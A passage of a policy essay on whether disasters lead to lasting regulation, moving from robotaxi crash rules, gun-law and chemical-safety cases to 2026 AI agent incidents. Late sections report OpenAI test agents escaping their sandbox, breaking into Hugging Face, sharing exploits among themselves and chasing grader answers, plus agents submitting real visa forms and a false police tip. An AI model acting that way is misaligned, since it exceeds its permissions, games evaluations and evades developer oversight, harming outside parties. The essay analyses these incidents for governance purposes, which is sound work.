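The agency used powers it already had, so the crash-reporting duty began almost at once. Cyber incident reporting has been much slower because Congress made it depend on a new rule. But an order is easier to undo, and this one originally required 24-hour reports for only three years. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) reports that one of President Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing it.

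The new administration kept the order but loosened it from June 2025. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the change replaced the one-day reporting deadline with a five-day one. Companies also no longer have to report some crashes causing less than $1,000 of damage, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The four extra days make little difference to statistics but matter more after a crash like Cruise's, where the first account shaped what regulators and reporters believed for weeks.

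Crash counts are also hard to compare without the distance driven, because a company with ten times as many cars can have more crashes even if each car is safer. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan for a permanent rule that might require companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled. NHTSA still relied on the order in a 2026 filing. The order has outlasted a change of president and officials have used it to punish a company, so it meets the test for durable reform, though the agency could weaken it again without asking Congress.

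### Congress and California

Herzberg's death may have helped stop a federal law. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have blocked states from regulating how self-driving cars perform (known as preemption). It would also have let each manufacturer eventually sell up to 100,000 cars a year that did not meet existing safety standards. A similar Senate bill was waiting for a vote when Herzberg died. Some Democratic senators already objected to it, and the crash gave them a strong argument for delay. The Senate bill expired at the end of 2018.

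A new SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her name and voted against it, and preemption was again among the concerns (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

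Driverless trucks have fared better in Congress. In May 2026 another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill with a section on them, which is summarised in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Manufacturers would have to produce a "safety case", a documented argument that a truck drives at least as safely as a human, and the government would have to give the crash-reporting order a firmer legal basis. The section is part of a larger renewal that Congress wants for other reasons, but this helps only once Congress acts on the renewal. Holland & Knight (2026) found no further progress by late July, and APTA's *Congress Passes Continuing Resolution and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension Act* (2026) reports that Congress instead extended the existing law to December 11.

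NHTSA is also planning its first standards for how self-driving cars must behave, with tests to measure that behavior. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, told Bloomberg that he wanted the standards finished before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). They could arrive nearly eleven years after Herzberg's death. Meanwhile, the agency has proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in cars that no human will drive.

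California had rules for self-driving cars before either crash. Companies need DMV permits to test or deploy driverless cars, and separate permission to carry paying passengers. Police could not ticket a car with no driver, a gap the state closed in 2024. Since July 2026, an officer can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

### Waymo after its competitors left

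Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gained most from both exits. It kept operating in Arizona after Uber's suspension and began a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018. It also kept its San Francisco permits when Cruise lost its own. Waymo's paid rides nationwide rose from about 100,000 a week in August 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025, a period in which GM gave up on Cruise.

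This could still have made the roads safer. Suspending the least safe company raises average safety even if the others learn nothing, and Waymo's own researchers report fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. There is less evidence that the remaining companies fixed problems regulators had already pointed out. San Francisco's fire department was complaining in 2023 that robotaxis blocked its crews. In July 2026 Morrison was still telling companies to fix this, and *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on a new proposal in Congress for federal standards to prevent it.

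Waymo's trouble on freeways is a better test of whether the threat of suspension works. Earlier in 2026, its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and the company recalled thousands of vehicles and stopped freeway rides. It later resumed the rides, and the cars entered construction zones again. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV banned the cars from California's freeways on November 11, calling their driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV left the rest of Waymo's permit in place, a milder sanction than it had imposed on Cruise.

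Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). One state's permit therefore changed the company's behaviour nationwide within a week, which suggests that the sanction does influence a company that is still operating and has a large business to protect. Waymo's first pause had been brief retrenchment, which the company ended when it chose, but it needs the DMV's consent to end the second one in California.

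## How often disasters change policy, and how long the change lasts

People still write about the elixir deaths, thalidomide and the Exxon Valdez partly because laws followed them. Accidents that changed nothing tend to get less attention, so the famous cases make reform look more likely than it is. This selection bias can be large. Suppose that 100 serious accidents led to ten new laws, and that scholars later wrote about all ten of those accidents but only five of the other ninety. Readers would see reform after two-thirds of the accidents they read about, when the true rate was one in ten. Finding the real rate requires a list of events compiled without regard to what happened next, and two research teams have worked from such lists.

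### Natural disasters in 85 countries

Most earlier research on whether disasters change policy rested on one case or a few, according to Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They compared 85 countries instead. In 2005 governments had adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations plan that set out 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, grouped under five priorities such as early warning and education. Countries scored their own progress on each activity from 1 to 5, in four rounds of reports between 2007 and 2015. Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy change as

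ΔP = P(2011–15) − P(2007–11)

where P is a country's average score across the five priorities. They then looked at the disasters each country had suffered from 2007 to 2011, using four measures: the number of events, the deaths, the people affected and the economic losses. They divided each measure by the country's own long-term average:

H = average for 2007–11 / long-term average

An H of 2 means the disasters were twice as bad as the country was used to. Dividing by the country's usual level matters because the theory concerns shocks, and a flood that would shock one country may be ordinary in another.

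Sixty-three of the countries reported progress, but it was almost unrelated to disasters. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, so countries with unusually bad disasters improved a little less, if anything. The result held whether the long-term average covered ten years or forty, and it held after the researchers allowed for income and starting scores. Nohrstedt stressed in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) that the type of disaster made no difference either.

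Results varied widely between countries. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their 30-year averages, and Japan's included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain, while Japan's did not change. The largest gain, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual. Because about three-quarters of the countries improved anyway, a researcher who looked for progress in a badly hit country would probably have found some. Someone who studied only Chile would conclude that disasters drive reform.

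The scores are the weak part of the study. Officials scored their own countries, nobody outside verified the results, and Nohrstedt and colleagues checked only the two most improved countries against other evidence. A reform that raised one of the 22 activities by a full point would move a country's overall score by only about 0.05, so an important statute could easily go unnoticed. The scores also exclude most local changes and any changes after 2015.

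Even so, the null result is more discouraging because these governments had already agreed to a list of measures. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was full. A bad run of disasters still did not make them adopt the measures faster, so having a proposal ready clearly isn't enough for reform, though it may be necessary.

### Mass shootings and American gun laws

Gun policy offers a cleaner test, because mass shootings are sudden and American states keep full records of their bills. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared about 25 years of gun legislation in states that had just had a mass shooting and states that had not. A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the next year by about 15 percent. Shootings with more press coverage had larger effects. Per death, mass shootings led to dozens of times as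 many bills as ordinary gun homicides, which kill far more Americans.

Legislators acted on the attention, but most bills fail, and the laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. Republican-controlled legislatures enacted markedly more laws that loosened gun restrictions. The researchers found no significant change in the laws enacted by Democratic-controlled legislatures, and no significant overall rise in laws that tightened restrictions.

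A Republican legislature had reasons to loosen gun laws after a massacre. Many of its members believed that armed citizens could stop a gunman, and they had bills ready that would let more people carry guns in more places. The shooting put guns on the agenda, and the majority passed what it already wanted. A shock of this kind strengthens whoever holds power and has a proposal. After an AI agent failure, a legislature that already favoured lighter regulation could likewise present a national law overriding stricter state rules as its solution.

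Voters did not necessarily approve. Yousaf (2021) found in *Sticking to One's Guns* that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings happened. Because these counties might differ from others to begin with, Yousaf also compared successful shootings with failed ones and got similar results. But a party will rarely lose its state majority because of a drop that size in one county, so legislators could ignore it.

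The gun study covers a period before the gun control movement became as well organised as it is now. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that after future shootings, advocates of stricter laws would be better informed and "ready to promote specific policies". Their opponents have organised too. By then, more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions, so a new law could take effect and still go unenforced there.

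### Why some reforms outlive their sponsors

A durable reform has to survive after it becomes law. *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik 2008) follows several large American reforms for years after Congress enacted them, including tax reform, airline deregulation, farm subsidies and emissions trading. None was a response to a disaster in the way the drug laws were, but they had a similar political weakness. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008) describes them as serving the general public without the support of strong interest groups, and often against the wishes of such groups. Kelman was not a neutral reader, because he had run one of the reforms, an overhaul of government purchasing in the 1990s.

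Patashnik argues that the reforms that lasted replaced the old arrangement of agencies, committees and interest groups with a new one. Before airline deregulation in 1978, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress lifted the controls on routes and fares and then abolished the board, so an airline that disliked competition had no agency left to appeal to. The airlines also bought planes and built hub airports to suit the new market. Returning to the old system would have meant recreating an agency and writing off those investments.

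The 1986 tax reform, by contrast, did not last. Congress removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, a bargain that economists in both parties admired. But the committees that wrote tax law kept their powers, and lobbyists kept their access to them. Over the following years Congress raised the top rates and added new tax breaks. Nearly everyone had gained a little from the simpler tax code, but they did not organise to defend it.

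Reforms can also create their own defenders by giving people something to lose. Patashnik and Zelizer recall that President Johnson expected older Americans to mobilise behind Medicare, their public health insurance programme, once they had it, and they did. Some of Medicare's sponsors had also hoped it would lead to similar coverage for other groups, but it did not. A programme's supporters may therefore protect what they have without helping to extend it to others.

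People who benefit from a safety rule are less likely to defend it, because they don't know that it spared them an accident. Companies that have already paid to comply are usually more promising defenders, but a new rule doesn't have them yet, so it is most vulnerable in its first few years.

### The regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, is more pessimistic about financial reform. His *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which a crisis lets a political entrepreneur pass a reform over the industry's objections. Regulators then implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts it back. Coffee argues that this happens because protection against a financial crash is a "political orphan". Even the groups that normally speak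 for investors may side with the banks, since tighter rules can reduce lending and employment.

His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010 after the 2008 financial crisis. It made large banks undergo regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank has enough capital to survive a severe recession. Coffee (2018) thought these tests may have been the act's most useful part. In May 2018 Congress loosened them, with votes from both parties. It also raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest federal rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply some of those rules to banks above $100 billion. The 2018 law also created the free credit freezes that followed the Equifax breach.

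Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets and had grown into the size range where Congress had told supervisors to loosen oversight. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the looser approach after 2018 had impeded supervision of the bank. The old stress tests might not have saved it, though, because rising interest rates caused much of its trouble and the tests of that period mostly used scenarios with falling rates.

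The 2018 law left most of Dodd-Frank in place, so Coffee's metaphor of a sine curve, which returns to where it started, overstates the decline. The law kept the requirement that many derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) go through clearing houses, which guarantee that both sides will pay. Clearing houses earn fees from this and banks have built their systems around it, much as Patashnik would predict. The stress tests for medium-sized banks, by contrast, cost those banks money every year and created no business for anyone else.

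### The explosion at West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders, and wrecked nearby homes and schools. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already had a Risk Management Program for plants that hold dangerous chemicals. That August, President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety, and the EPA began strengthening the programme's rules, which it has been revising ever since.

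| Date | What the EPA did | President |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Issued the new requirements | Obama |
| June 2017 | Delayed them by 20 months | Trump |
| December 2019 | Repealed or weakened the main ones | Trump |
| March 2024 | Restored and expanded many of them | Biden |
| March 2025 | Announced that it would reconsider them | Trump |
| February 2026 | Proposed to cut them again | Trump |

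The 2017 rule, the main response to the explosion, came out one week before Obama left office. It would have made plants hire an outside auditor after an accident, made refineries, paper mills and chemical makers study safer ways of working, and given people living nearby more information. It did not add ammonium nitrate, the substance that had exploded, to the list of chemicals the programme covers.

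Industry groups petitioned against the rule at once. In 2016 federal investigators had announced that the West fire was set deliberately, though the government's chemical accident board had not settled on a cause. If it was arson, the industry could now argue that better safety audits were beside the point. That does not really follow, since a store of explosive material near homes and schools is dangerous however a fire starts, but it gave the new administration a reason to reconsider the rule. A federal court struck down the 20-month delay in 2018, but this made little difference because most of the rule's deadlines were still years away, and the EPA repealed the main requirements before they arrived. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), most of the key provisions never went into effect.

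The 2024 version ran into the same difficulty. EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule* records that the agency rejected a petition to reconsider it in December 2024. Three months later, under a new president, the agency decided to reconsider the rule. Most of the restored duties do not bind companies until 2027. EPA's February 2026 proposal would change 14 parts of the regulations and rescind most of the duties to inform the public. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that industry, states and environmental groups have challenged each version in court, and that most of the cases are dormant.

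The agency expects the cuts to save companies roughly $235 million to $240 million a year. It is also reasonably concerned that publishing detailed information about chemical stocks could help an attacker. Its other main reason is weaker. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects to burdening plants where there is no "specific data" showing that the current standards reduce accidents. But companies have never had to follow most of these requirements, so nobody could have collected such data. Limit up-limit down, by contrast, ran as a pilot first.

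Further accidents have not led the EPA to withdraw its proposal to weaken the rule so far. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that accidental releases that hurt or killed people had risen by nearly 50 percent in recent years. In May 2026, while the proposal was open, a chemical tank near Los Angeles threatened to explode and 50,000 people had to leave their homes, according to LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane still expected the EPA to finish the cuts by the end of the year, according to its *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). On September 24, *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from the environmental law group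 Earthjustice, still described the cuts as a proposal.

The same group counts 113 deaths at plants in the programme since 2004, or about five a year nationwide. That is low enough for companies to call new requirements excessive, and the deaths are too scattered for the families to form much of a lobby. No company had yet spent enough on compliance to want the rule kept.

The 2019 revision kept some duties to plan with local emergency services, in a weaker form. The programme itself continues because Congress required it in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, and only Congress can abolish it. The EPA made the additions after West at its own discretion and took nearly four years to write them. An agency that starts work on AI agents after a failure could easily take as long, and a new administration would then take office before any developer had spent money on complying with the rule.

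### How well these cases fit AI agents

Floods and shootings may be poor guides to a technology with few settled rules. Governments have managed floods for centuries, and most rich countries in the disaster study were already changing their policies very little. American gun politics is deeply entrenched, with two organised sides that have spent decades explaining away each new event. Few people hold such firm views about AI agents. A first serious failure might therefore change more minds than another shooting does, and a legislature with no existing AI agency to protect might be freer to act.

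The speed with which states copied California's breach notification law gives this some support, since identity theft from company databases was then a fairly new problem and neither party had much invested in it. But states were much slower to require companies to secure their data, so a problem's newness seems to make it easier to pass some kind of law without helping the more expensive requirements pass.

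The objection also weakens the evidence on survival less than the evidence on passage. Much of the derivatives trade was barely regulated before 2010, so Dodd-Frank was partly an attempt to write the first rules for a new kind of product. Patashnik's explanation depends on who has invested in a reform, which applies to new industries as much as to old ones. If anything, AI developers are better placed than chemical companies to resist regulation, since they can argue for having none without first undoing thirty years of existing rules.

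The large studies can't give the odds that an AI failure will produce lasting reform. The disaster study measures average progress, not the odds that a single event leads to a law, and the gun study counts bills on one subject in one country. They do justify assuming that a given failure probably won't produce lasting reform unless there are specific reasons to think otherwise. The newness of AI agents may raise the chance that a failure leads to some law, but it also means that no profession, agency or business yet depends on that law and would fight to keep it.

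## The Hugging Face break-in and the response in Washington

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment, and they had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, so this was a major agent failure even though the damage was modest. Members of Congress introduced two bills within two days of learning that the agents were OpenAI's. By early December, none of the bills that followed the break-in had become law.

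### What the agents did

OpenAI used a difficult evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking and tried to keep the agents off the internet. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and exposed login details to reach the internet and then Hugging Face, and they shared their discoveries with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never meant to release.

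The test helps explain why the agents kept going. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but some had read a public paper about the test and came to believe that the grader would also check how they had got the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. A few agents declined to take part, and one described the activity in its reasoning as "clearly unethical".

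Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It told law enforcement but did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the event on July 21, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI was far more candid than Cruise had been about its dragging accident. But in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what those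 signs meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI concluded that a monitoring system like the one it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning an alarming event that revealed a larger danger but did limited damage. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security experts had long expected AI regulation to need a "Three Mile Island for AI". The comparison fits in one respect, since Three Mile Island also did little visible harm. But the nuclear industry told Congress in 1979 that its safety systems had worked, while OpenAI wrote that this incident "should never have occurred". A developer that admits this has less room to oppose new rules outright, though it can still dispute their content.

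### What Washington had already done

Before the break-in, much of the argument in Washington was about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then sought to limit state AI laws through an executive order on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws. It also cut states with "onerous" laws off from certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

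States kept passing AI laws anyway. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 131 enacted in 2025. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

The administration's attitude to AI risk changed in April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Mythos alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing such concerns. In early June, Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order states explicitly that it creates no mandatory licence.

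Later that week, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on Mythos and Fable, its more restricted public version, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the controls applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to switch the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards.

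The June measures were aimed at models that the public could use or would soon be able to use. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage in July, so a pre-release test would never have applied to it.

### Why the reporting laws may not have applied

California, New York and Illinois have laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to report a "critical safety incident". OpenAI may not have had to report this one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, explains that this is because of how the laws define the term. The definition is identical in all three.

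The laws list four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. That leaves the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get around its controls. Three things must be true for it to apply:

- The model used deceptive techniques against the developer.
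- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The way it did so showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents got around its restrictions, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone or just used every means available. The second condition is easier to meet, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment and did not plan an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to meet, because this break-in cost little and came nowhere near causing mass casualties.

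They wrote before OpenAI published its full account in August. There, the company treats the break-in as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions no human directed, and warns of "loss-of-control incidents". A state attorney general could quote those words to argue that the third condition was met. But if the duty to report depends on the developer's own later analysis, the report will come too late to be of much use. Officials need the report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but under these laws they must establish the deception before they are owed a report. Even then, the developer has to supply little more than a date and a short summary.

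California's data breach law has a much simpler trigger, which does not depend on the intruder's intent or on whether anyone has lost money. A similar rule could apply whenever an AI agent enters an outside system without permission, a test the Hugging Face break-in would clearly have met.

### The bills of July 23

Congress, the White House and federal agencies had taken or proposed a dozen notable steps by early December. Only two were binding, and both came before the break-in.

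| Date | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Dead |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Binding on federal agencies |
| June 2026 | Order inviting companies to submit models for testing | Voluntary |
| June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding for about two weeks, then lifted |
| July 23 | Lieu-Moran shutdown bill | Proposed |
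| July 23 | FRONTIER Act | Proposed; under revision |
| September 29 | AI companies' safety accord | Voluntary |
| October 1 | Hawley-Murphy liability bill | Proposed |
| October | Task force's demand that companies disclose incidents | No new statute behind it |
| October | Guidance on control incidents | Voluntary |
| November 18 | Cyber and AI review board | Proposed |
| December 2 | SAFE AI Act | Proposed; discussion draft |

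Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, including a loss of control. Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

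The bill lets CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, decide which companies, models and incidents the law would cover. CISA still hadn't finished its cyber incident reporting rule in November 2026, and the details of a shutdown law could easily take as long.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, is more detailed. Its main authors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and put the heaviest duties on the biggest companies.

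| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model that uses more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a risk report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pass a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
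| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Pay a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously |

Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one, if the model posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

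The bill lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident in its own right, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. The emergency power would probably not have applied, because nothing at Hugging Face came near its thresholds. The bill would also make this power the only way a federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. That could rule out improvised measures like the June export controls, depending on the reasons officials gave for them.

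Obernolte and Trahan had already published a longer draft of this bill, the Great American AI Act, in June, so the break-in did not produce it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft as joining a growing number of AI proposals on Capitol Hill. They revised it in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. They narrowed its preemption of state laws, which won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Trahan urging Congress to act "before the next major incident".

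Oil spill legislation was in much the same position when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, with a text ready and its critics already known. But this bill had been pending for less than two months, compared with fourteen years for the spill bills, so fewer people had had time to commit to it.

### One break-in, many remedies

By late August, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed containment failures of their own, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). The problem therefore no longer looked like one company's mistake, but people drew very different lessons from it.

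Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because an investigator's requests look like an attacker's. It then used a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, told Kahn and Forlini that governments were more likely to restrict open models with strong hacking abilities, and might then owe companies protection in return. Jake Williams, a security researcher, suspected an ordinary failure of controls in OpenAI's laboratory. Birkland similarly found that each explanation of the Columbine shooting came with someone's preferred remedy.

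In September the Senate was working on its own framework. On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to Senate leaders asking for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would leave states free to go further (ARI, 2026). The coalition cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers. That same month, Australian officials learned that an OpenAI agent had breached their Medicare portal in June.

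On September 29, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met privately with AI executives, and the White House announced that the executives had signed a pledge of safety commitments. Trump called it "morally binding". The pledge makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and describes layers of controls and audits companies should have. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes no penalty for a company that falls short. On September 30, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, warned against "empty declarations".

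He was speaking at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that an agent is a product and that a company that makes one recklessly should pay for the harm it causes. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make companies liable for such harm (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). News had just come out that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the SEC and tried to hack an Education Department website.

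The plan Hawley announced would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to the companies. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that existing hacking laws can require proof of intent, which suits human defendants better than software. He recommended strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless.

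The difference would matter in a case like Hugging Face's. OpenAI could deny recklessness because it had tested its closed environment before using it, while Hugging Face could point to the signs that staff saw in May. Neither argument would decide the case under strict liability. Hugging Face has an advantage over most victims of identity theft because it knows who caused its loss.

### The case against binding rules

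The White House and most of the Republicans at Hawley's hearing put competition with China first. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about AI but said the country must keep innovating and not "fall behind China". Competition with China is a stronger objection to rules that delay a model than to rules that require a report after something goes wrong, because a 90-day suspension would certainly slow a company's research and an incident report to the Commerce Department hardly would.

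David Sacks, who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued instead that the leading companies wanted complicated safety rules because only they could afford to follow them. Drug regulation gives this some support, since the cost of trials keeps out smaller firms. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this objection by limiting audits to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

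Large companies may also want federal rules because those rules would be weak. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, whose own agents had misbehaved, had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and fears that it could forestall stronger regulation later. Offering Congress a ready-made bill is close to what Khanal and colleagues meant by calling technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs".

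Supporters of a single national standard also argue that it would help the federal budget. CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on his assumption that state laws are holding adoption back. The estimate is also an argument for a single set of rules, which could be strict.

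The administration's best evidence is probably from June, when it acted against Anthropic's models within days and got stronger safeguards in about two weeks, without waiting for Congress to create a new regulator. No statute in the earlier cases worked that fast. But this kind of pressure depends on who is in office. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government, and a future president could drop the June arrangements just as easily.

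In July, Kahn and Forlini reported that the White House was reviewing a compromise proposal for an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body. Companies would join voluntarily at first, and membership would become compulsory only once the body's safety assessments had proved reliable. He did not ask for mandatory safety measures.

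The price limits on shares are a good precedent for trying a system before making it permanent. They began as a pilot, and the data it produced helped them last. But that pilot bound every exchange from the start. FINRA's authority also comes from outside the industry, since federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it and the SEC oversees its rules. A voluntary body for AI would have neither required membership nor government oversight, and the company with the weakest safety practices would have the most reason to stay out.

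### Visa forms, a false tip and two federal definitions

In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on real websites during testing. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

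In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong, so a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have saved a few days at most. To shorten the rest, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, which would cost more.

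A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, although the wording sounds like a legal duty. The task force later put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to use.

The day after that meeting, three agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. They were CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. As Hoefer summarises it, the guidance is voluntary and contains two definitions that the state laws lack:

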